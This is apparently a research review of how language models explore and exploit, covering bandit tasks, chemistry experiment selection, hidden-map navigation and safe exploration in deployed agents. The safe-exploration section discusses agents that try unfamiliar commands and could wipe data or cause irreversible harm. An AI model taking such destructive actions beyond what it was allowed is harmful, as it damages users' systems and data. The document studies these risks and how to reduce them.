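These weights strongly affect choices. Under the payout and drift variances that Zhang and colleagues list, the standard deviation approaches 9.3 points for a machine nobody has played for a long time and is about 2.2 for a machine in constant use, a difference of about 7 points. GPT-4o-mini's weight of −8 turns that difference into a penalty of about 56 points, so the neglected machine would have to look about 56 points better for the model to be equally likely to choose either. DeepSeek-R1's penalty is about 17 points. People give the neglected machine a bonus of about 6 points.

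The models rarely went back to a machine they had stopped using. For GPT-4o-mini without thinking, a choice model using only value assigned the actual choices an average probability of 36%, where chance is 25%. Adding uncertainty raised this to 94%. For people, it raised the figure only from 52% to 53%. GPT-4o-mini's next choice was almost always predictable from which machine was already well known, similar to the rigid choices Wang, Ward and Zhang found at nearly every sampler setting.

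It is less clear why the models stayed, because the fit can barely distinguish habit from an aversion to uncertainty when an agent hardly ever switches. For GPT-4o-mini, adding a repetition term to the fitted model that already included uncertainty made almost no difference to its predictions. UCB's weight of −10, which has the wrong sign, is another reason for caution about the fit. The estimates for the simple algorithms are also shaky in this task. For epsilon-greedy, the online appendix gives an uncertainty weight of −0.8 in one table and −7.8 in another.

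The prompt may also have led the models to treat the average payouts as fixed. It said that the machines "provide uncertain rewards over time" and that the game had 300 rounds, but not that the averages would drift. A tester could test this explanation by adding one sentence about the drift and checking whether the weights move toward zero.

Thinking lowered regret in every comparison and moved the uncertainty weight toward zero in every model except GPT-4o-mini. Four thinking set-ups ended with regret close to the human figure of 1,509, although the models' standard errors were mostly between 170 and 250. These set-ups explored less than people did. In the last round, DeepSeek-R1 exploited in 84% of runs, compared with 77% for people.

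The human result depends on including a repetition term, and Witte and colleagues found that their own participants were averse to uncertainty. The language models clearly differ from these 31 men, but it would be too strong to say that people seek uncertainty and models avoid it.

### What thinking did on matched histories

Xiong and colleagues (July 2026) reached a different conclusion about thinking. They tested ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with and without thinking. They gave the models matched histories of choices and payouts, because a model that thinks makes different early choices when it plays freely and so faces different evidence later.

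Thinking made the models' choices follow estimated value more closely and reduced the randomness that was the same at every level of uncertainty. It did not lead the models to favor options for the information they would provide, or make the randomness of their choices depend more strongly on uncertainty.

The two studies differ mainly on the information bonus, and their results on noise are more alike than their conclusions suggest. In the two-armed task of Zhang and colleagues, thinking lowered decision noise in all five comparisons, with the largest drop in Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the four-armed task, noise fell in three models and rose in two.

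### Why the two studies might disagree

The two studies may disagree because they tested different models. Xiong and colleagues used only open-weight models, while most of the models in the other study were closed. But DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are also open-weight, and they had two of the three largest uncertainty weights in the two-armed task, so open weights can't explain the disagreement. Differences in size or training still could. The instruction to think out loud raised DeepSeek-V3's uncertainty weight by almost 2.8 and GPT-4o-mini's by less than 0.4, so its effect clearly depends on the model. Ten models that respond like GPT-4o-mini would give roughly the result that Xiong and colleagues report.

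The size of the information bonus depends on the equation used to measure it. Without a repetition term, DeepSeek-R1's uncertainty weight falls from 3.6 to 2.0, and that of o3-mini with high thinking falls from 2.6 to 1.6. The equation can also change how a model compares with people. On low thinking, o3-mini has a slightly larger uncertainty weight than people in the softmax model, but only about half the human weight on relative uncertainty in the probit model. The choice of equation probably doesn't create the bonus, because DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini with high thinking keep a clearly positive weight in all three versions of the equation, as do Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 when they write out their reasoning.

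The difference between free and matched histories seems the most promising explanation, because the estimate in the two-armed task may depend heavily on a single round. The learner in the fit starts each game with a standard deviation of 10 points for both machines. A machine's first payout cuts its standard deviation to about 3, so in the second round the untried machine's is about 7 points higher. Once both machines have paid out, the gap never exceeds 2 points in the rest of a ten-round game.

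An agent that tries each machine once and then always takes the one with the higher average can still appear strongly drawn to uncertainty. Its second choice is directed exploration, because it picks the machine it has no information about, but its later choices are not. Zhang and colleagues simulated such an agent, as the epsilon-greedy algorithm with $\varepsilon = 0$, in games of 300 rounds. Its fitted uncertainty weight was 3.3, close to DeepSeek-R1's 3.6. The fit also gave it a large tendency to repeat its last choice, equivalent to 12.5 points. The two estimates are consistent because the agent must overcome that tendency once, in the second round, when a weight of 3.3 on a 7-point difference in uncertainty adds 23 points, more than the 12.5 needed.

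DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini with high thinking show a milder form of the same combination, with repetition terms of 4.7 and 4.6 points, compared with 1.1 in people. They may therefore be trying both machines at the start and then mostly staying with the better one. The comparison is rough because the simulated games were 30 times as long. Also, an initial round of testing leads to a high weight only if the later choices contain very little noise. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the fitted weight was negative in both short and long games, even though that algorithm also pulls every arm once at the start. Thinking did make the models' choices less noisy.

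If the matched histories already contain payouts from every option, the model has no untried option to choose, and both studies could be right. Thinking might make a model try new options without giving a larger bonus to options it has tried less often. In the printed Gemini answer, the model went back to a machine with two payouts when the other had three. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because one answer can't show how often the model did this.

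Two tests would help to decide between the explanations:

1. Refit the two-armed data without the second round of each game. If the uncertainty weights of the thinking models fall to near zero, they came mostly from trying the untried machine.
2. Give the models from both studies the same matched histories, with zero, one or three payouts from the less-known machine and the same average wherever there is one. A graded bonus should make one payout more attractive than three. A rule of trying everything once should matter only at zero.

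The second test should also include one-choice games, to rule out a constant taste for less-known machines.

Trying every option once can still greatly improve performance. The Decoder reports on experiments in which researchers trained language models on the models' own reasoning in decision tasks. Having the model try every action brought performance close to optimal, and a bonus point for each new action raised the share of actions tried from 50% to 70%. Training without written reasoning had little effect, and allowing more tokens for reasoning improved decisions. These models seem to have been able to use results once they had them, and their main weakness was leaving actions untried.

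### Newer evidence and newer models

Two later papers test gathering evidence separately from using it, and both find that reasoning helps more with using it. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* (2026) had people and a broad set of models gather evidence and then use it to make a decision, and compared them with the best possible strategy for each part. Extended reasoning greatly improved how the models drew conclusions from evidence but only modestly improved how they chose what to sample. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2026) gave models separate exploration and exploitation problems in several kinds of bandit task. Reasoning models showed the most promise on the exploitation problems.

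This pattern fits the results of Xiong and colleagues better than a general claim that thinking produces directed exploration, but it doesn't contradict the two-armed results. A modest improvement in sampling could include a new habit of testing every option. Also, a task that separates gathering evidence from making a decision removes the trade-off that defines a bandit, where trying one machine means giving up a chance to earn from another.

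All of these numbers describe models that are old by the standards of December 2026. The GPT-4o-mini version dates from July 2024 and the o3-mini version from January 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most recent model in the main runs, played its games in August 2025. Between January and March 2026, Zhang and colleagues added runs with other temperatures and with 300-round two-armed games, mostly using the same models. DeepSeek-V3.2 replaced the older DeepSeek models, so the researchers warn that differences from the main runs may reflect the new version rather than the new setting. Xiong and colleagues tested the most recent large set, ten models, but their July 2026 paper could not include the strongest models released that autumn.

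Newer models reason much better, so they should make fewer averaging and counting errors and show less of the apparent noise those errors cause. It is harder to guess whether they have developed an information bonus, because thinking has so far improved models' use of evidence more reliably than their search for it. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) studies a separate matter, performance in open-ended settings, using a game about combining elements to discover new ones. Anyone testing a current model should use the published weights as a guide to which patterns to look for, and measure the model's own exploration profile from scratch.

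## Measuring exploration in longer agent tasks

In a bandit task, the tester lists the arms and controls how much the agent knows about each one. An agent repairing software has no such list and could run almost any command, edit any file or ask the user a question. Nobody can say in advance how uncertain the result of each action is. An observer often can't tell which action looked best to the agent, so it is unclear which actions count as exploration.

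A single action can also bring both reward and information. If the coding agent edits a function and reruns the tests, it may make the seventh test pass and also learn how the rest of the module works. The edit looks like ordinary progress in the log, although the agent may have chosen it over another edit because the result would reveal more. The Horizon Task uses forced choices to separate what the agent knows about each option from the reward it expects, but in a longer task the agent's earlier actions determine both.

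### What can replace a list of arms

One substitute is a reference model, a statistical model fitted to the same results the agent has received. It estimates the value of each option and the uncertainty of that estimate, so the tester can check whether the agent favors uncertain options. The ideal learner in Gershman's task serves the same purpose and has the same weakness, since the agent's own estimates may differ from the model's.

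Another is to make gathering information a separate kind of move. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2026), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, adapted the board game Battleship so that on each turn a player either asks a yes-or-no question about the hidden ships or fires at a square. The researchers turn each question into a short program and run it on many boards that fit the evidence so far. If the answer is "yes" with probability $p$, and answers are always correct, the expected information gain in bits is

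$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A yes-or-no question yields 1 bit of information on average if both answers are equally likely, and 0.47 bits if "yes" has a 90% chance. GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout asked questions that yielded no information 14.6% and 18.5% of the time, respectively, because the answers already followed from the evidence.

When testers can't calculate uncertainty, they can still count what the agent finds. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, list checkpoints in advance, such as locations, important objects and things the agent can operate. They then let the agent act without a task for up to 100 steps and report the share of checkpoints it discovers. In a small artificial world, testers can also count moves that neither bring the agent closer to anything new nor advance the task.

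| Measure | What it shows | What it can confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty from a reference model | Whether choices favour options the model is unsure about | Avoiding uncertainty and searching near past successes |
| Information gain per question | How much each question should teach | Poor question writing and little interest in information |
| Coverage of checkpoints | How much the agent found | Information seeking and random wandering |
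| Needless moves | How much effort the agent wasted | Noise and forgetting |

### Five models choosing experiments

Akke and colleagues used a reference model to study GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. Their seven datasets already held results for most or all of the candidates, so they could look up the outcome of each experiment a model proposed. In one dataset, the candidates were 1,728 chemical reactions, each with a different combination of ligand, base, solvent, concentration and temperature. The model proposed five reactions per round for ten rounds and saw a growing table of results. One version of the prompt gave the real chemical names, a second replaced them with generic labels, and a third removed the chemistry and gave the options names such as "birch" and "Lamborghini".

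To split each selection into value seeking and uncertainty seeking, the researchers extended the probit model for two arms to a choice among many candidates. Their reference model was a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar candidates give similar results. After each round it gave every candidate $x$ a predicted value $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, both rescaled to common units. The choice rule was

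$$P(\text{choose } x) \propto \exp\left(w_\mu\,\mu(x)+w_\sigma\,\sigma(x)\right).$$

A positive $w_\sigma$ means an information bonus. In the version without chemistry, with reasoning turned on, the fitted $w_\mu$ was about 2.3 and $w_\sigma$ was about −2.8. Between two candidates with the same predicted value, the models were therefore about 16 times less likely to pick the one that was a standard deviation more uncertain. They chose less uncertain candidates than UCB, Thompson sampling or even a greedy rule that always takes the highest predicted value did.

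A negative weight can show that a model searches locally, but it doesn't prove that the model dislikes uncertainty. The researchers also ran directed evolution, a rule that takes the best candidate so far and changes one component at random. This rule never calculates uncertainty, but its weight was very low too, because its choices always lie close to a tested candidate. The fit also can't distinguish UCB from Thompson sampling, because it leaves out total uncertainty. The researchers omitted that term because it hardly changed during a campaign, since the models tested only a small part of each search space.

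Simpler measures also indicate that the search was local. Akke and colleagues define novelty as the share of a candidate's components that differ from its nearest tested neighbour. The reasoning models scored about 0.3 lower than random selection from the untested candidates, or about 1.5 fewer changed components in a five-component reaction. But random selection is a demanding standard, because any agent that uses what it has learned will avoid unpromising regions. The greedy rule and UCB also scored below random selection, by about 0.25 and 0.15 respectively. The models stayed closer to tested candidates with reasoning than without it.

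### What the models wrote and what they chose

In their reasoning traces, by contrast, the models invoked exploration 92% of the time, and they mostly acted on the specific ideas they wrote down. A typical trace contained about seven hypotheses. Roughly 40% of these were exploratory, for example that an untested ingredient might work well with a particular partner. The models went on to use about 65% to 85% of the ingredients or settings they recommended in such hypotheses, compared with about 10% to 25% of those they warned against.

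This is compatible with the lack of correlation between stated intent and novelty or rarity. A model can do what it wrote by trying an unused ligand, while keeping the other four components (base, solvent, concentration and temperature) of its best reaction. This would also explain why stated intent had a weak positive correlation with coverage gain, which counts ingredients and settings used for the first time.

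Akke and colleagues then gave the language models a tool that ran a statistical model on the data. The language models chose whether the tool should rank candidates by UCB, predicted value or another standard rule, then made the final selection themselves. With the tool, their uncertainty weight moved about halfway toward the weights of the statistical methods that seek uncertainty. Stated intent now correlated positively with novelty, rarity and coverage gain, but the selections were still only about as novel as the greedy rule's.

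In the last step, the researchers removed the table of past results from the prompt, so the models could learn from the data only through the tool. The models' uncertainty weight rose to about that of a Thompson sampler, and the link between stated intent and actual exploration grew stronger. The researchers had also switched off a filter that let the models exclude candidates, so they tested the two changes separately on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the effect came from removing the table.

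They call the underlying habit "context-stickiness", meaning that the models build their choices around the data points in front of them. The models' beliefs followed the same pattern and tended to swing too far toward each new batch of results, even after a correction for measurement noise. A rational agent can't predict which way new data will move its beliefs, because if it could, it would already have moved them that way. The overreaction counts against the explanation that the models stayed near old candidates because they were clinging to what they had learned in training.

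In the version without chemistry, removing the history raised the novelty of the two models' selections by about 0.05, but it remained roughly 0.2 below that of random selection, so "restored" overstates the effect on exploration. Removing the history had no detectable effect on the quality of the results.

### Whether the models can't explore or won't

Akke and colleagues conclude that the models lack competence rather than preference. They argue that instructions and rewards can change what a model prefers, but a model that can't locate the uncertain regions needs outside help. To test this, they told the models to consider every candidate and to think about reducing uncertainty for later rounds. The instruction had no detectable effect on novelty, rarity or coverage gain, while the tool helped. They acknowledge that testing one instruction doesn't support a strong conclusion.

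Another of their results supports the competence reading more directly. A second language model read each trace and estimated how unsure the first model was about each ingredient. These estimates barely correlated (about 0.1) with how little the data revealed about that ingredient. The models may therefore not know which ingredients they lack information about, although the second model may also have misjudged the traces.

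In Battleship, too, part of the weakness was in choosing the most informative question. Grand and colleagues had a language model propose several questions, then used the calculated information gain to choose among the model's own questions. This raised the average gain by up to 0.227 bits.

The claim about history also has outside support from *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), in which models had a limited number of queries to find the highest point of a hidden curve with many moderate peaks and one tall, narrow one. With 36 queries, GPT-5 reached 85% of the maximum height, while a simple rule that sampled widely and then searched near its best point reached 94%. In a second task, models searched a tree in which some branches started well but led nowhere. GPT-5 reached 58% and a simple rule reached 94%. Splitting the same number of queries among several independent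 runs improved the models' results, although the researchers proved that it could not help an ideal searcher. Periodically replacing the full history with a summary also helped. Both changes shorten the list of past results that a model reads, so context-stickiness would predict the improvement, but a shorter context could also reduce ordinary mistakes.

Some of Akke and colleagues' own evidence points toward preference. In the reaction dataset, the best ligand is an obscure one called CgMe-PPh. GPT-5.4 described it as "unknown, high risk" and often as a possible high-value target for exploration, but chose it in only 5.6% of its selections when it saw the real names, compared with 48.5% when the chemistry was hidden. In 63.3% of its selections with real names, it used X-Phos, which is far more common in the chemical literature.

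The high rate of exploratory language is also weak evidence that the model prefers to explore. The prompts described the work as active learning, asked for choices that "maximize discovery potential" and required the model to explain its strategy, so a model could mention exploration in nearly every trace just because of the prompt. The test without history is ambiguous because the model sees the data only through a tool that ranks candidates, and any exploration may come from the tool's ranking rather than from the model.

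Competence and preference probably both play a part, and a tester could separate them by adding two tests. The first would show the model pairs of candidates and ask which one's value is more uncertain given the data. If the model often answers wrongly, it lacks the competence to direct its exploration. The second would list each candidate's predicted value and uncertainty, and vary whether one or nine rounds remain. Every campaign in the study had ten rounds, so the study can't show whether models explore more when they have longer to use what they learn. If a model is given the uncertainties and still avoids the uncertain candidates with nine rounds left, the reason can't be that it is unable to identify them.

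### Counting needless moves on a hidden map

It is much easier to see what is uncertain on a map, where an unvisited square is plainly unknown, than in a space of 1,728 reactions. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) placed 13 models on grids where each model could see only its position, the directions open to it and any task item on its square. Some items became available only after the model had completed others. The items had random names such as B4KD, so the models couldn't guess their order.

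The researchers always know which squares are worth heading for. These are the unvisited squares next to ones the agent has already visited, and the squares with items that are ready to complete. A move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any of them. When several such squares exist, almost any move approaches one of them, so the rule also counts moves that retrace old ground too often. For example, an agent that steps up, back, down and back again has now been on the middle square three times, and the fourth move is an error. The type of error depends on the situation:

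- If no item is ready, the agent needs to explore, and a needless move is an exploration error.
- If the final goal is ready, or nothing is left to discover, it is an exploitation error.
- If the agent could usefully do either, it counts as both.

Models with fewer exploration errors succeeded much more often. The logarithm of the exploration error rate explained 95% of the variation in success across models, while the logarithm of the exploitation error rate explained less than 1%. Part of the link between exploration errors and success follows from the task design, since an agent has to find the items within a limited number of steps to finish. The measure also doesn't show why an agent explored. An agent that always walks to the nearest unvisited square makes few errors, whether or not it would give up any reward for information.

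An agent can also have a high error rate without acting at random. All the models ran at temperature zero. When Park and colleagues added a summary of the visited squares, the reachable unvisited squares and the items that were ready, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63% to 93% and its exploration error rate fell from 0.30 to 0.05. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite improved by a similar amount. The summary contained only information the models had already read, so much of their wandering came from losing track of the map. In a choice model without a term for memory, this wandering would appear as decision noise.

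One sentence telling GPT-4.1 to prioritise exploration also lowered its exploration errors and produced the highest success rate of the four prompts tested. A similar instruction had little effect in the chemistry tasks. This contrast fits the competence reading, because an instruction to explore is easier to follow when the agent can tell which places are new. But the studies used different models, so the difference in tasks may not fully explain the contrast.

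Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both completed every map, but Gemini spent a larger share of its moves on unvisited squares than Claude did in the second half of their runs. In one example, two routes were equally long and Claude took the one that avoided unvisited squares. Such choices are useful to a tester because the routes differ only in the information they offer. If other items remain to be found, choosing the unvisited route could be information seeking. If only the final goal remains, the information has no further use, and the same choice looks more like a constant preference for the unknown.

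### Gathering evidence and using it

An agent may also fail after gathering good evidence because it draws the wrong conclusion. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) measured this failure separately from poor evidence gathering in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, an earlier version of *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs*. In their task, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three buttons blocked in any round, and then names the biased one.

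Suppose an agent is right in 50% of games. The researchers keep the evidence it gathered but replace its final answer with the most probable one, and accuracy rises to, say, 60%. The agent therefore loses 10 points through poor inference. If a near-optimal player that also chooses its own button presses would be right in 70% of games, the agent loses another 10 points through poor sampling.

People named the biased button in about 61% of games, and GPT-5 mini, the best model tested, did about as well. The models differed mostly in inference. The loss from poor inference had a correlation of −0.99 with success, compared with −0.47 for the loss from poor sampling. Extended reasoning mainly helps with inference, so the best reasoning models drew conclusions at least as well as people, but the top quarter of people still chose their button presses more effectively.

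Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a choice model and found that the language models' button presses followed the evidence more loosely than people's did. This may reflect decision noise, but the fitted model has no information bonus, so a language model could also get the same low score by favoring buttons it had tried less often. Whatever the reason for the presses, the performance loss shows that they were less useful than they could have been.

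### Why Little Alchemy 2 seems to give the opposite result

Pan and colleagues reported that most language models explore mainly because of uncertainty, which seems to contradict Akke and colleagues. Pan's group used Little Alchemy 2, a game about combining elements in which only about 1.3% of possible pairs produce anything. In 500 attempts, GPT-4o found 35 elements on average, Llama 3.1 70B found 25 and people found 42. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 found 177.

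The researchers used each element's uncertainty and empowerment to predict whether a player would choose it. Empowerment is an estimate of how many further discoveries an element could lead to. For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. People used both uncertainty and empowerment. The older language models gave empowerment almost no weight, while o1 gave both measures more weight than people did.

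The apparent contradiction depends largely on what each study means by uncertainty. Pan and colleagues calculate it for a single element as

$$U_e=\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{t_e+1}},$$

where $T$ is the number of trials and $t_e$ is how often the player has used the element. After 100 trials, an unused element scores 2.1 and one used 20 times scores 0.5. Akke and colleagues calculate uncertainty for a whole combination, from how close it is to combinations already tested. An agent that takes its best reaction and swaps in an unused ligand would look strongly uncertainty-seeking by the element count and strongly uncertainty-avoiding by the distance measure.

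That doesn't completely remove the disagreement. Akke and colleagues' rarity score also depends on how often a model has used each ingredient, and their models scored below random selection on it. The remaining difference may come from the models, which were more than a year apart, or from the games. In Little Alchemy 2, every success adds an unused element to the inventory, so a player who tends to try the newest element will seem to seek uncertainty. Scoring the same choices with both measures would show how much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions.

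The count is also an imperfect guide to what a player can learn. The rules of the game are fixed, so once a player has tried a pair, they learn nothing by repeating it, even if both elements are rare. The weight on uncertainty also rose sharply with sampling temperature. Temperature adds randomness, which should pull the estimated weight on a true information bonus toward zero in this kind of regression. More likely, the models repeated fewer old combinations at higher temperatures and so spread their choices over more elements. Most of their new combinations failed. Some of the exploration attributed to uncertainty may therefore be noise.

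Pan and colleagues examined the layers of Llama 3.1 70B to find out why it neglected empowerment. The signal for uncertainty was strongest in layer 2 and the one for empowerment in layer 72, while the signal that best predicted the model's choice was in layer 1. They infer that the model decides before it has worked out what an element could lead to. Switching off the empowerment signal reduced the model's use of empowerment, but switching off the uncertainty signal made most of its answers invalid, so that test can't show whether the signal caused exploration. An early layer may just register how often a word has appeared in the prompt, which is close to what the uncertainty formula measures.

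### Training and the newest models

Training can reduce how much of an environment an agent discovers. Ye and colleagues trained two small models with reinforcement learning that rewarded only completed tasks, then let them explore household, science and crafting environments without a task. Coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8% of checkpoints in Qwen3-4B and from 22.2% to 12.6% in Qwen2.5-7B.

In Qwen2.5-7B, much of the drop came from stopping early. It used about 50 of its 100 steps before training and only about 9 afterwards. A model rewarded for finishing may learn to end episodes quickly, which is different from having a weaker tendency to explore what it doesn't know. But stopping early doesn't explain every drop. In the household environment, Qwen3-4B took more steps after training and still found slightly less.

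Qwen3-4B completed 77.2% of tasks when task training alternated with training that rewarded coverage, compared with 73.9% after task training alone. Letting it explore before each task raised this to 79.5%. Among failed attempts, the share of repeated actions was 63.4% after task training and 24.9% after the mixed training. The drop in coverage therefore resulted from what these models were rewarded for, and reinforcement learning doesn't have to cause it. Low coverage isn't typical of large models either, since Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% of the checkpoints without any of this training.

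Newer models are far better at working out unfamiliar environments. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments that an agent has to learn by acting in them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of the environments, but frontier models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

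These scores show that the model can discover what it needs to know, but not how it explored. It could have chosen actions for what they would reveal, tried every available action once, or varied its actions and made good use of what it found. A tester could learn more by applying the rerun test just before the model first tries an unfamiliar action, then repeating it with only the number of remaining steps changed.

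## Consequences for safe exploration

Safe exploration means learning about an environment without causing unacceptable harm. Dario Amodei and colleagues listed it in 2016 as one of five practical problems in AI safety. In their example, a cleaning robot may try different ways of mopping but should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

The bandit tests measured choices among harmless options, where a bad pick lost the agent only points. Applying their results to deletions, payments and web forms is an inference. The calculations below illustrate how risk would build up under each source of exploration. They aren't estimates for any real agent.

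### How risk builds up under each source of exploration

With fixed noise and a 0.1% chance of a harmful slip at each step, the probability of at least one slip in 1,000 independent steps is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.63.$$

If an agent slips at random on about 1 in 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one slip is about 10% over 100 steps and more than 99% over 5,000. To keep that chance below 1% over 1,000 steps, the slip rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000. A tester would need to see roughly 300,000 steps without a slip to be 95% confident of a rate that low.

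Real slips are probably not independent. Suppose one task in ten puts the agent in a confusing context where it slips on 1% of steps, and it never slips elsewhere. The average rate is still 0.1%, but over ten tasks of 100 steps each, the chance of at least one slip is 48%. In that case, finding the confusing context would help more than making the agent less noisy everywhere.

If an agent's choices vary more when it is more uncertain, most of the risk comes early. Suppose the chance of a harmful choice at each step starts at 0.2% and halves every 100 steps as the agent learns. The chance of at least one harmful choice then levels off at about 25%, and more than half of that risk falls in the first 100 steps. Moving the agent to an unfamiliar system would raise its uncertainty, and therefore the risk, again.

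An agent with an information bonus can cause harm without any randomness. Suppose it has 20 unfamiliar commands available, each with an independent 5% chance of doing serious damage. If the agent tries each command once, the chance that at least one does serious damage is about 64%. After that, the bonus for trying those commands is mostly gone, whereas a noisy agent would keep making random errors.

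The upper confidence bound algorithm adds to this danger because it scores each action by the favourable end of its uncertainty range. If the agent expects a command to be worth 50 points, with a standard deviation of 10, a bonus of two standard deviations raises the command's score to 70. A cautious rule would subtract the two standard deviations instead, giving a score of 30.

Whether the most dangerous actions are also the ones the agent knows least about depends on the environment. Commands that purge data or change permissions may be unfamiliar partly because people rarely use them. But ordinary deletion is also dangerous, and every coding agent knows how to do it. Language models have also tended to avoid uncertain options in longer tasks, which suggests that a large information bonus may not be the main risk for many of them. An agent that avoids uncertain options can still be unsafe,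 because it may also fail to read the manual or the log before it acts.

### Why an agent that tries everything ends badly

Much research on reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can return to any earlier state, so no mistake is permanent. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped that assumption and asked what happens to an agent that never stops looking for something better.

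Their strongest result concerns agents that are asymptotically optimal. For such an agent, in every environment $\nu$ that a computer program could simulate,

$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\to 0 \quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

$V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the future reward the agent can expect under its policy $\pi$, given its history $h_{<t}$, and $V^{*}_{\nu}$ is the most it could expect under any policy from the same point. Both range from 0 to 1. The standard is fairly weak, because an agent in a trap it cannot escape still meets it.

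The proof runs as follows:

1. Take a course of action for which the opportunity keeps coming up, and suppose the agent eventually stops trying it.
2. Some possible environment matches the real one in everything the agent has seen, except that one more try would bring maximal reward forever.
3. The agent can't tell the two environments apart without making that try. If it never does, it isn't optimal in the second environment, which contradicts the guarantee. It must therefore keep trying everything, infinitely often.
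4. If one course of action has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving $n$ tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which shrinks to zero. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, it is below 1% after 500 tries.

The agent avoids destruction only if opportunities to destroy itself stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call this being "incapacitated", because an agent in the real world that can no longer destroy itself has probably lost most of its ability to do anything. They don't define "destroyed" because the proof applies to any event. For example, the agent would either wipe the customer database or permanently lose the ability to do so.

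The proof assumes that the real environment offers no way to earn nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. That assumption is easy to accept for a deployed agent. The others fit less well:

- The guarantee has to hold in every computable environment. No language model comes close to that, given that GPT-4 with a basic prompt abandoned the best arm of a simple bandit in most of its runs.
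- The agent can't rule out any environment in advance, whereas a language model already knows a lot about what common commands do.
- The result concerns an unlimited future. It gives no probability of disaster within 1,000 steps.
- The environment never restarts. An operator can restore a coding agent's files from a backup, though not an email it has sent.

The theorem shows that a designer can't expect an agent both to find the best option in every possible world and to stay safe in a dangerous one. It doesn't imply that a deployed agent will destroy anything.

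An agent that weighs what it might learn by exploring against what it might lose can decide to stop. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and the agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that this time never comes. Trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent gives up. Giving up in this way may cause an agent to miss large rewards, but it also stops the agent from testing things that could kill it.

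They also propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by handing control to a mentor, and is more likely to do so the more it expects to learn. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers. This approach is safe only if the mentor is safe. They also point out that a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because the sequence is unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if the agent proposed it.

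### Matching the remedy to the cause

The simplest way to make a noisy agent's exploration safer is to remove harmful actions from those available to it. If the agent explores by picking uniformly among its available actions, it can't pick a destructive command that isn't among them, and it won't look for another way to issue that command.

Reducing the noise also helps, but how much depends on the kind of noise. Suppose an agent rates a harmful command 30 points below the alternative, and its decision noise is 4 points. It will pick the command about once in 1,800 choices, which gives a 42% chance of picking it at least once in 1,000 choices. Halving the noise cuts that 42% to about 0.03%. If the agent instead slips at a fixed rate of 0.1%, however bad the command looks, halving the rate only cuts the risk over 1,000 choices from 63% to 39%. A lower sampling temperature should therefore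 help most when the model already rates the command well below the alternative.

An agent with an information bonus calls for different measures, because limiting its actions leaves its reason to explore in place. It may look for the same information by another route. Its operator can provide safe sources, such as documentation, a preview of what a command would do, or a copy of the system to experiment on. The operator can also put a price on irreversible harm:

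$$\text{score}(a)=\mu(a)+b\,\sigma(a)-\lambda\,p(a)\,c(a),$$

where $\mu$ is the estimated value, $\sigma$ is the uncertainty, $b$ sets the size of the bonus, $p$ is the probability that the action goes wrong, $c$ is the cost of the damage that nobody could undo, and $\lambda$ sets the price. Suppose the agent knows one tool well and values it at 60 points, with a standard deviation of 1. A barely known tool is worth 50, with a standard deviation of 10. With $b=2$, the scores are 62 and 70, so any price above 8 points stops the agent from trying the second tool on the live system. In a disposable copy the price is zero, and the agent can try it there.

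A designer cannot set such a penalty directly in a language model, and has to approximate it through training, instructions or a separate program that checks each action. There is some evidence on how well these substitutes work.

### Letting the agent quit

An uncertain agent that is allowed to stop and ask can do so instead of finding out by trial. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* with 12 models in 144 risky scenarios, where another language model simulated the tools. The instructions were well meant but omitted important details. In one example, a user asks the agent to give Alice Smith delivery access to a smart lock without specifying which Alice Smith.

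One prompt told the models that they could quit, and another told them that they must quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. Safety and helpfulness were each scored from 0 to 3. The first prompt raised safety by 0.17 on average, while the second raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

| Model | Safety: ordinary prompt | Safety: told when to quit | Tasks quit |
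|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0% |

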